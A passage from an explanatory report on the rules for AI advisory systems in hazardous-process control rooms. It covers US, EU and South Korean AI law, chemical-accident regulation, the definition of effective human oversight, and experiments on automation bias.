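The 2025 memorandum also requires a way for users and the public to give feedback, and appeals for people affected by AI-enabled decisions, though appeals are of little use during a runaway reaction.

The change to the training requirement is small but unfortunate. In 2024, OMB defined automation bias and told agencies to train people to combat it. The 2025 text still requires training to prepare people to interpret the output, act on it and manage the associated risks. An agency can cover automation bias as one of those risks, but it could also run a course that teaches people to read the display and always trust it.

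The 2024 and 2025 fail-safe requirements are harder to compare. The 2024 requirement was firm but applied only where a person could not practicably intervene at once. An agency running the hypothetical reactor might have argued that 12 minutes was enough time for a person to intervene, so the requirement did not apply. The 2025 requirement covers every high-impact use, but an agency can avoid it by showing that a fail-safe is impracticable or does not fit its existing practices.

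Neither memorandum specifies what a fail-safe has to do, but both require one in the AI functionality itself. An advisory system that withdraws its recommendation and alerts the operator when its sensor readings conflict would fit that wording better than the reactor's automatic trip, which an agency might cite because it limits the harm from bad advice.

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document the minimum practices, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer approves them, although the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. This exemption could matter for control rooms because advisory software there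 often starts as a pilot, and operators can follow wrong advice as easily during a pilot as after full deployment.

The White House (2025) said the new policy would remedy bureaucracy that had slowed agencies' adoption of AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises how much of the earlier policy remains. The Federation of American Scientists finds similar elements in both memoranda but calls the newer approach more flexible and agency-driven, which better describes its oversight and fail-safe requirements.

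#### How two transport agencies apply it

The Department of Transportation (DOT) regulates the movement of hazardous materials. Its *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is dated 26 August 2026, but the effective date still reads "July XX". The policy applies to DOT employees and contractors and expressly excludes AI that regulated companies use or develop. It would cover a model that DOT officials used to help decide whether a company could ship a toxic gas in a new container, but not the software the company used to load the gas.

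DOT requires human oversight in all five phases of an AI system's life, from design to disposal or transfer. The amount of oversight depends on how often and how persistently people use the system, and on its impact. When AI contributes to a document recording a final departmental action, a qualified and responsible employee must review and validate the results. The policy repeats the definition of high-impact AI but not the list of uses presumed to be high-impact or the fail-safe requirement. Both still apply through M-25-21, because the department's offices must also comply with federal policy.

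One of the policy's record-keeping rules could make oversight harder. DOT keeps the prompts and outputs of generative AI for seven days and then destroys them automatically, unless staff have moved them into an official record system. If nobody recognises an answer about a hazardous shipment as an official record, it could be destroyed before anyone discovers it was wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, takes a stricter approach to exceptions. In its compliance plan, NTSB (2025) repeats the presumption about hazardous chemicals and does not expect to grant any waivers. It also considers whether AI could influence the conclusions of an investigation. It suspends noncompliant AI immediately, then assesses whether the system can be fixed. Immediate suspension is sensible for an office that analyses accidents, but at a working plant,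 switching off an advisory system during an emergency could leave operators without information they depend on. The requirement in M-25-21 to discontinue such systems "safely" therefore matters more at a plant.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to private companies. Article 2 defines high-impact AI as a system that can significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and that is used in a listed area. The listed areas include the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and nuclear facilities. The Act takes its definitions of these materials and facilities from an existing law on nuclear security and radiological emergencies, so the category covers sites such as fuel plants as well as power stations.

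The list has no general entry for chemical plants, so the reactor adviser would not be high-impact at an ordinary chemical works, but it could be if the reactor processed nuclear fuel. The list also includes energy supply and drinking water production. South Korea's energy law counts petroleum fuels as energy, so an adviser at a refinery is more likely to be high-impact there than in the EU, where the European Commission excludes refining from gas supply.

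Article 34 sets out what companies must do for high-impact AI:

- prepare and carry out a plan for managing risks;
- explain, as far as technically feasible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it;
- protect users;
- ensure that people manage and supervise the system;
- keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable.

The article does not specify whether the supervisor must be in the control room, how quickly they must be able to intervene or what they must know about the process. The science ministry can set out more detailed measures and recommend that companies follow them. A company that has taken equivalent measures under another law may count as having complied. Nuclear companies are likely to rely on this, because their licences already impose strict requirements on control rooms.

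The duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A company that buys an advisory system and uses it only in its own plant may count as a user. The vendor would then be responsible for arranging supervision in a control room it does not run, and could do little more than write good instructions and design the software so operators can override it. A vendor must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm the result. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

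### What chemical-accident law already requires

Chemical-accident laws regulate the chemical process, including any software that affects it, whether or not that software is AI and however much it influences a decision. A company therefore has to examine a new advisory system even when no AI law regulates it.

#### The Seveso III Directive

The EU's Seveso III Directive, 2012/18/EU, applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. Sites with larger quantities fall into an upper tier with heavier duties. The directive excludes radiation hazards, most transport, and pipelines outside the sites, so it would not cover a system that advises on leaks in a gas network.

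Every company covered by the directive must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. An upper-tier site must have a formal safety management system, while a lower-tier site can use simpler arrangements in proportion to its hazards. Annex III lists what the system must address, including the hazards of normal and abnormal operation, staff roles and training, operating procedures and the planning of modifications. It also lists alarm management, so a company that installs software to rank alarms or suggest responses must cover that software in its procedures.

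Article 11 sets a stricter duty for modifications that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. The company must review its safety documents, update them where necessary and inform the authority of the updates before it makes the change. The directive does not specify whether software can be such a modification, so the company has to judge the software's effects. The reactor adviser would probably qualify, because a wrong "continue" could stop the operator from responding, but an electronic manual probably would not.

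#### The American process-safety standard

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, has a process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119. It applies to processes that contain more than set quantities of listed chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. A company that wants to add the reactor adviser to a covered process has the following main duties.

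1. Analyse the hazards. The analysis must cover human factors and the consequences if controls fail, and the company must revisit it at least every five years. For the adviser, the team should consider what happens if it recommends "continue" during a cooling failure, or displays nothing at all.
2. Manage the change. Before making it, the company must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must authorise it.
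3. Update the operating procedures. These must explain the consequences of leaving the safe operating limits and how to correct or avoid a deviation. They must also state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators.
4. Train the people affected before they start up the changed process. Operators also need refresher training at least every three years, and the company must verify that they understood their training.
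5. Review safety before startup if the modification is significant enough to change the written safety information about the process.

OSHA's standard does not mention AI, but a non-binding appendix lists "computer program revisions" and changes to alarms and interlocks as examples of equipment changes. A company would struggle to argue that software which tells operators when to stop a reaction is exempt from the change procedure. The software may recommend a quench, but under the third duty the written procedure must still make a qualified operator responsible for an emergency shutdown.

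The standard is difficult to apply to model updates because it exempts a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that satisfies the design specification, from the change procedure. This works well for a pump, but a retrained model can have the same inputs, screens and manual version as the old one and still give different advice in an emergency. If the specification covers only the inputs and screens, the company could treat every retraining as a replacement in kind. A better specification would state what the model must recommend in a set of defined emergencies, so that a model that gave different advice would have to go through the change procedure.

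The standard requires the company to verify that operators understood their training, but not to measure how often they reject wrong advice. An operator can pass a written test on the adviser and still follow its wrong advice to continue when the coolant alarm sounds.

#### The risk-management rules and their pending revision

The Environmental Protection Agency runs a parallel Risk Management Program under 40 CFR Part 68. OSHA's standard protects workers, while the program also covers harm outside the site. It requires companies to take measures to prevent accidental releases and limit their consequences (DLA Piper, *EPA proposes revisions to the prescriptive Risk Management Program*, 2026). In the program's strictest tier, the requirements for hazard analysis, management of change, procedures and training closely match OSHA's.

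EPA expanded its Risk Management Program rules in 2024. In February 2026, its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed changes to that expansion, including to the requirement to analyse safer technologies. The proposal covers 14 substantive issues and would rescind several of the most significant amendments, according to Spencer Fane's briefing *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The comment period had closed by 7 August 2026, and the law firm expected a final rule later that year. The 2024 version remains the law until a final rule takes effect.

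For an advisory system, the most important part of the 2024 expansion is the authority to stop work. In the strictest tier, a company must let a qualified operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely, if there is potential for a catastrophic release. Companies have until May 2027 to comply. This is the closest any of these American rules comes to guaranteeing that a person in a private control room can overrule software that recommends continuing. The guarantee may not survive, because Spencer Fane describes the proposal as an attempt to align the program more closely with OSHA's standard, which has no equivalent. The duties to analyse hazards and manage changes are more likely to survive, because OSHA's standard also contains them.

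A site below the quantity thresholds still has a general duty under the Clean Air Act. It must identify the hazards of accidental releases and take steps to prevent them, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Rule Clarifying “Applicable Requirements” Under Title V Program*. A rule published on 25 September 2026 confirmed that regulators do not implement this duty through the operating permits that large sources of air pollution need, though the duty still applies. The duty sets no specific procedure for software, but a company that knew its advisory software gave dangerous recommendations and did nothing would find it hard to show that it had met the duty.

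### What safety regulators have added on AI

Safety regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects companies to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce those risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. The paper covers human factors and the consequences of failure, and offers principles but creates no new legal duties.

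The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, has started to reconsider its rules for automated transport. Its December 2025 notice, *Hazardous Materials* (2025), asked for comments on how drones, driverless trucks and other highly automated systems could carry hazardous materials safely. The notice is an early step and creates no duties.

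The current rules depend heavily on having a person present. Most hazardous shipments must carry papers that identify the substance and explain how to respond to an accident, and firefighters learn to look for them. A driverless truck may have nobody on board to hand them over. The Association of American Railroads suggested automatic messages that would immediately tell responders the location and cargo. These would help only if the system sending them still worked after the crash and had the right cargo on record.

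The National Tank Truck Carriers, a trade group, wants automated vehicles to meet the same safety standards as human drivers, whether the automation drives or only assists, so the standards would also cover decision support. According to the notice, the International Association of Fire Fighters feared that automation would reduce safety.

### The rules applied to the reactor adviser

The table assumes that a company uses the adviser on a reactor holding enough dangerous material to come under the chemical-accident rules.

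| Rule | Who must comply | Human role required |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (United States) | A federal agency, or possibly a contractor running the plant for one; not a private plant | Trained users, with human oversight and intervention suitable for the use |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | The adviser's vendor, if the reactor is part of a nuclear facility; nobody at an ordinary chemical plant | People who manage and supervise the system |
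| Seveso III Directive (EU) | The company running the site | Staff with defined roles and training; no specific check on advice |
| OSHA's process-safety standard (United States) | The company running the site | Qualified operators responsible for emergency shutdown, trained before startup |
| Risk Management Program, strictest tier (United States) | The company running the site | As under OSHA's standard, plus authority for the operator in charge to shut down the unit from May 2027, unless the agency repeals it |
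| Clean Air Act general duty (United States) | The company running the site | None specified |

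## What the human-oversight requirement asks of makers and users

The American and South Korean rules require oversight or supervision but leave both terms largely undefined. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, lists five things that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, and requires the provider to design the system so that they can. Article 26 requires the deployer, usually the company running the site, to choose and support those people. In a control room, the overseer will normally be the operator.

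According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The risks covered include those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Accepting every recommendation on a busy shift is arguably such misuse, so a provider should not design a system that depends on operators always being attentive.

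The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this wording that not every high-risk system needs every measure in full. But a provider whose software advises on runaway reactions would struggle to argue that any of the five was disproportionate.

### The five abilities in a control room

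Clause (a) covers understanding what the system can and cannot do, and monitoring it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour. An inspector could ask an operator to explain, without consulting the manual, when the advice is likely to be wrong. A useful answer would name conditions such as a new raw material, a start-up or a sensor under repair. The operator also has to notice when one of these conditions occurs, so the screen should show how old the data are and which sensors have dropped out. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list in Article 14 covers the system's output but does not mention its input. This omission is awkward for a chemical plant, where a faulty measurement is one of the most likely causes of wrong advice.

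Under clause (b), the overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The clause applies to all high-risk systems but singles out those that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, as decision-support systems do. The word "remain" suggests that one warning during induction is not enough. Nobody can observe awareness directly, so an inspector would have to look at behaviour, such as whether operators check another gauge before accepting advice and whether they ever reject it. A log of 400 recommendations with no rejections could mean that the advice was excellent or that nobody was checking it.

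Clause (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. If the screen shows "continue", the operator needs to know whether the software has found the process safe or merely found no sign of trouble in the data it received. If "90%" appears beside the recommendation, the operator should be able to explain what the figure measures. It might be the share of similar past cases in which the advice was right, or only the model's estimate of its certainty.

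Under clause (d), the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An operator can override a recommendation by doing something else, so no special button is needed. An observer can check whether the operator may do so at once, with the ordinary controls and without asking permission. Reversal is harder because some actions can't be undone. An operator can reopen a valve but can't undo a quench, so the only chance to disagree with a quench is before it happens.

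The last ability, in clause (e), is to intervene in the system or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Stopping an advisory system does not stop the reaction, so a safe state is presumably one in which the advice disappears, the screen clearly shows that the system is off, and the alarms, controls and automatic trip keep working. A screen that freezes with the last recommendation still on it would be worse than no screen. A company can test this in a drill by having someone press the button and watching whether the crew can run the process without the advice.

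Article 14 also requires two people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance). One operator can therefore legally quench a reactor, or decide not to, based on a system's recommendation.

### What the provider builds and what the company arranges

The provider can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the company to carry out, or do both. Providers may therefore be tempted to move measures out of the software and into the manual. A display that flags stale data takes time to develop, whereas a sentence telling operators to watch for stale data takes almost no effort to write but probably achieves almost nothing. The best argument against relying on the manual in this way is the general requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively".

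#### The instructions for use

The provider passes its share of the work to the company through the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what they must contain, including:

- the level of accuracy to expect, the metrics behind it and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which use or misuse may endanger health and safety;
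- information that helps people interpret the output, where applicable;
- specifications for the input data, when appropriate;
- the human oversight measures;
- maintenance, software updates and any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance;
- how to collect and interpret the logs, where relevant.

A chemical company would learn very little from a single accuracy figure. Software that always recommended "continue" would be right almost all the time in a plant where the cooling fails once in ten years. The company needs to know how many real emergencies the system missed and how many false warnings it gave. Both figures are missing from the public accounts of the Port Arthur trial. Article 13 requires metrics without specifying which ones, so a buyer should ask for these two in the contract.

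#### The company's duties

Under Article 26, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the company must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Competence has to include knowing the process well enough to doubt the advice. Authority means the night-shift operator can stop an expensive batch without first phoning a manager. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight and assume that is enough. Training records would be better evidence, as would a few cases in which operators rejected the advice without penalty.

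If the company controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. On a chemical site, this arguably includes calibrating the sensors that the software reads. This duty would partly make up for the missing reference to inputs in Article 14, though it places the burden on the company.

The company must also monitor the system according to its instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform both the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A serious incident requires further reporting. Before introducing the system at a workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

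Companies must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months is very short for a hazard that arises once in a decade. The logs may record what the software recommended but not what the operator did next, which is usually in the control system's records. A company that wants to know whether its operators check the advice needs to keep both sets of records and match them by time.

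#### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures that help staff develop AI literacy. They need not guarantee a specific level for any individual, so a short online course might now be enough.

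For high-risk systems, the change makes little difference, because Article 26 still requires the necessary competence and training. It matters more for software outside the high-risk class, such as the reactor adviser when a vendor sells it separately for use in an ordinary chemical plant. The weakened Article 4 is the only one of these four articles that applies to such software. In practice, the company would have to rely on the stricter training duties in chemical-accident law.

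### How far standards and guidelines have got

There is little official guidance yet on how to carry out these duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk. In them, the Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers, but sets no date.

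A European standard on human oversight is in draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition in September as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), part 3 of a series, with the draft number prEN 18229-3. According to DIN, the standard offers terminology, requirements and guidance, is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. It is therefore unlikely to settle what an operator can check in 12 minutes, and the company running the plant is not its main reader. The European standards bodies sent out part 1, on logging, for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

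The European Union has also told the Commission to request standards that make it easier to comply with both the AI Act and the product safety laws. A standard for pressure equipment could be more useful to a reactor manufacturer than a general one.

Providers cannot count on another delay if the standards are late, because the new dates are fixed, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) emphasises. Sterz and colleagues explain that following a standard creates only a presumption of compliance, so in a dispute a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective. They also worry that standards bodies, with so little in Article 14 to guide them, may write standards that courts later reject.

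### When oversight is effective

Article 14 does not define "effectively", so Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, propose a definition. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derive what a person needs to achieve it. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a soldier who merely approved a machine's targets would have little control.

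By their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The first is causal power, which means the person can do something that averts the danger. Their term for an option that lacks this power is "pseudo-option". Examples are a stop button that doesn't work and an intervention in a workplace that routinely ignores the overseer. An operator who discovers in the thirteenth minute that the reactor adviser was wrong can still press "quench", but this is also a pseudo-option because it is too late to avert the danger.

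Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a response. The overseer needs some understanding, though not a perfect one, of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would cause. Time pressure can prevent the overseer from gaining this understanding, and in extreme cases can take away causal power as well.

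Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, where so little happens that anyone's mind would wander. Operators in a control room where the cooling fails once in ten years face the same problem, although they have other work to keep them alert.

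The fourth condition is fitting intentions, which Article 14 does little to address. The overseer has to want to reduce the risk while giving reasonable weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues warn of a conflict when the overseer also uses the system to make decisions, like a recruiter who must both fill the post and watch for unfairness. Operators who use an adviser are in this position because they have to keep production going with its help while remaining suspicious of it. They still have a reason to save the batch even when heavy fines give their company a reason to comply with the Act.

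*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions with research on job design. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. In a plant, managers can address the problem more directly by making clear that an unnecessary quench is an acceptable loss.

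#### Responsibility

Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They caution that this is not a definition of legal responsibility. It still implies that an operator who had no independent reading and no time to look for one was not an effective overseer and, for the same reason, was not morally responsible for missing the error. A company that gives an operator an impossible check therefore cannot consistently blame them for failing it.

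An experiment involving a drone crash in *Don't blame me* (2026) supports part of this link. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. The result concerns what people felt, so it does not show that they watched the system less carefully. It does suggest that an operator who can realistically only press "accept" will not feel much in charge.

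The definition's weakness is the word "sufficient". An overseer needs sufficient power and knowledge, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much that is, because it varies with the situation. A company can therefore use the definition to find what is missing from its arrangements, but not to establish that an operator who seems to have everything required will catch the error.

### Green's objection

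Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) criticises the whole approach. Sterz and colleagues report that Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that there is little evidence people can do the oversight these policies require. Overseers accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. Training and confidence scores help in some studies but not in others. If oversight does not work, requiring it makes matters worse, because a flawed system then appears to have a safeguard, which helps to legitimise its use.

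Developers often build these systems because they expect them to outperform human experts, yet the law gives those same experts the job of correcting the systems.

The maker and user of an advisory system can both meet the oversight requirement and still make a chemical plant more dangerous. For example, a company might install the system, note in its hazard analysis that an operator reviews every recommendation, and use that review to justify removing an alarm or a second person from the shift. After an accident, the vendor could point out that the operator had the final say.

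Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies people caught automated systems' errors, and researchers are learning what helps them do so. Sterz and colleagues cite a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software acts alone. Otherwise it leaves the choice to a person. For certain tasks, limiting people to that set made their decisions more accurate. However, the guaranteed probability depends on new cases resembling old ones, and a plant emergency may not resemble anything in the records.

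A second reply is that the Act makes oversight only one of several requirements, and Article 14 aims it particularly at the risks that remain after the others are met. A provider cannot lawfully rely on a careful operator to make up for an inaccurate model. This answers the objection that the law substitutes oversight for quality, but companies may still do so in practice.

Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight, which is a more persuasive proposal than rejecting oversight completely would be. Process engineers already apply a version of this rule when they refuse to count an operator's response as a layer of protection unless it meets set conditions. Extending the rule to advisory software would mean not counting the operator's check as a safeguard until the company had tested it. Sterz and colleagues could accept this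 without giving up their definition, since it would supply the measure of "sufficient" that they leave open.

### Whether awareness can be a legal duty

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) give a legal analysis of the Act's clause on automation bias. To their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. They found almost no explanation in the drafting history for why this bias was chosen. Sterz and colleagues also find the clause out of place, since many other biases affect overseers, as do exhaustion and poor motivation.

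A duty concerning awareness is not absurd, since courts regularly establish what was in someone's mind, such as intent in a criminal trial, but it is unclear what would breach it. A provider could treat the clause as a duty to notify and put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a warning that changes nothing is not effective. On their view, evidence that operators over-relied on the system could count against the provider, who would risk a substantial fine.

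Another difficulty Laux and Ruschemeier raise is that the clause binds only the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. The company using the system controls how many alarms one person handles, how tired that person is and what happens to people who stop production, all of which can affect automation bias. Article 26 does not mention the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "necessary" competence and training it requires should include awareness of the bias, so that companies share the duty as far as they control the causes. This seems right, since otherwise the duty would not extend to the company running the control room.

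#### The problem of proof

Proving automation bias after an accident is difficult. One wrong decision is rarely enough, because a careful operator may also accept bad advice, for instance when every available instrument agrees with it. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions under controlled conditions, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a case this way would usually cost too much. They think courts will instead depend on experts who review the working conditions and the time stamps. If an operator accepted dozens of recommendations within two seconds each, an expert could reasonably conclude that nobody had looked at another gauge.

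A court must also know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of recruitment software whose provider counts selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This result fails the provider's test, but the company or a court might still judge it fair.

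Chemical processes cause less trouble here, because recorded temperatures and pressures usually show whether a reaction ran away. The exception is a quench that may have been unnecessary, since nobody can find out what the reaction would have done without it. Companies that train operators on a simulator can also avoid much of the cost by presenting wrong advice there and counting how often operators accept it.

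#### Too much doubt

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that the clause may give providers a perverse incentive to design systems that operators doubt, perhaps by attaching a warning to every output. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes can come to distrust it even when it is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act's focus on automation bias alone suggests that its drafters found it more tolerable for people to wrongly reject advice than to wrongly follow it. That preference may protect human autonomy in recruitment or welfare decisions, but it does not suit a reactor, where ignoring correct advice to quench is as dangerous as following wrong advice to continue.

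They propose that standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases, and should hold both providers and deployers responsible. A modest version would be a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. The best version would test each oversight arrangement experimentally, though they doubt that legislators will demand something so costly for every high-risk system. The cost looks easier to justify for the small number of systems that advise on explosions and toxic releases.

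The clause also does not cover systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk class by claiming that they do not materially influence decisions. Automation bias can make that claim false, because people may follow software that was only meant to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider the safeguards against this bias before claiming an exemption.

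### What would satisfy Article 14 for the reactor adviser

If the manufacturer supplies the reactor adviser as part of a category II vessel after August 2028, the adviser is high-risk. For that case, the table compares arrangements that would plausibly satisfy each clause with ones that would produce little more than the right documents.

| Clause | Would plausibly satisfy it | Satisfies it only on paper |
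|---|---|---|
| (a) Understanding and monitoring | Operators can explain that a temperature sensor reading low may produce a false "continue" | "Sensor error" appears in a manual's list of 40 limitations |
| (b) Automation bias | Operators have practised with wrong advice, and the company tracks how often they catch it | Operators sign a form stating that they have read about automation bias |
| (c) Interpretation | The screen shows which readings led to "continue" and which it ignores | The screen shows "continue, 97%" with no explanation of the figure |
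| (d) Override | The operator can stop the feed or quench at once, and managers accept the lost batch | The operator may override, but only after the shift manager agrees |
| (e) Stop | One switch removes the advice and leaves the alarms and trip working | The button stops the software but leaves the last "continue" on the screen |

A company could arrange everything in the middle column and still lose the reactor if the temperature sensor drifted. If the coolant alarm sounded and the adviser recommended "continue", even an operator who understood sensor faults and automation bias would be checking a temperature display with the same fault. The operator would need the pressure gauge on its own line, which Article 14 does not explicitly require.

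The provider's duties arguably extend to plant instruments, because clause (a) covers detecting anomalies and dysfunctions, and nobody can detect this fault by looking only at the data that caused it. The provider could reply that plant instruments are outside the AI system, but that argument is weaker. Article 14 also allows for measures that the provider identifies and the company carries out. The provider should therefore either show the independent pressure reading beside the recommendation or state in the instructions that the company must provide one within the operator's view. If it does neither, the operator can overrule the system at any moment but has no good reason to do so when it is wrong.

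## Automation bias: the errors and the experiments

An operator who can see an independent pressure gauge may not look at it, or may look and still follow the system's advice. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, since the 1990s, mostly with students in simulators. In the best-known experiments, people with a usually reliable aid did better than people without one while the aid worked, but much worse when it failed. The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about one in 20 to three in four, even among experiments on nearly the same task.

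Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice although other available information contradicts it, as when an operator quenches a healthy batch on the reactor adviser's recommendation while the pressure gauge reads normal. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the aid did not report it, as when the adviser displays nothing during a cooling failure and the operator misses the falling coolant flow. Following a wrong "continue" has features of both, because the operator follows advice by taking no action. It counts here as a commission error because the adviser gave advice.

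Neither error is evidence of bias if every instrument the operator can see relies on the same faulty sensor as the decision-support system, because the operator then has no way to detect the fault.

### How experimenters measure the errors

Experimenters train people on a simulated task, give them an aid that is usually right, and warn them that it can fail. Other instruments show the true state of the system throughout. At some point the aid misses an event or gives a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters record what each person does. In the better designs, the other readings stay hidden until someone clicks on them, so the computer can also log which readings each person checked.

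Some people would make the same mistake without the aid, so a control group does the task unaided. The comparison is simple for omission errors, since both groups face the same unannounced event. It is harder for commission errors, because people without an aid have no wrong advice to follow, but experimenters can still give both groups the same fault and count how many people in each misdiagnose it.

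### The flight-simulator experiments

In the founding experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research.

Eighty students took part, half of them with the aid. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid alerted the students to the events and gave instructions for responding, but it gave no alert for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges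 and map were always right.

| Events | Average correct responses with the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not report how the unaided students scored on the six events for which the aid gave wrong instructions, but their score can be worked out from the other figures. Of the students with the aid, only one resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

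Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, because they gained 11 correct responses when it worked and lost six when it failed. Skitka and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits.

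However, that total weights every event equally. If the events on which the aid failed had each mattered twice as much as an ordinary one, the aid would have done more harm than good. In a chemical plant, a decision-support system is most likely to fail in unusual conditions, when a mistake can be far more than twice as harmful.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether another person would help. She assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs on a similar task, with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. The pairs did no better. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. This is evidence against assuming that two people at one display make two independent checks. It is weak evidence about a colleague with separate instruments and time to use them, because the second student watched the same screen and had multiplication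 problems to solve. According to Skitka, a parallel study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

### The supervisory-control experiments

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task much closer to a process operator's job. The task was supervisory control, in which a person watches an automatic process and steps in when something goes wrong. The process was the life-support system of a space capsule, with faults such as leaks, stuck valves and broken sensors. For each fault, participants had to find the cause, choose a repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. They also had to log a carbon dioxide reading every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random.

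The first experiment involved 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The aid gave the second group a diagnosis and the third a diagnosis with a list of actions. For the fourth group, it also carried out the actions once the student confirmed them, which is still less automated than software that acts unless someone stops it. The experimenters told everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

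While the aid worked, the students who had it diagnosed nearly all the faults correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group. Those with the most automated version were also the fastest, taking 21 seconds to identify a fault, compared with 28 for the other aided groups. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Six of the 14 students who received only a diagnosis followed the wrong one, as did seven of the 14 with the list of actions and five of the 14 with the most automated version. In the unaided group, one student in 14 got the same fault wrong.

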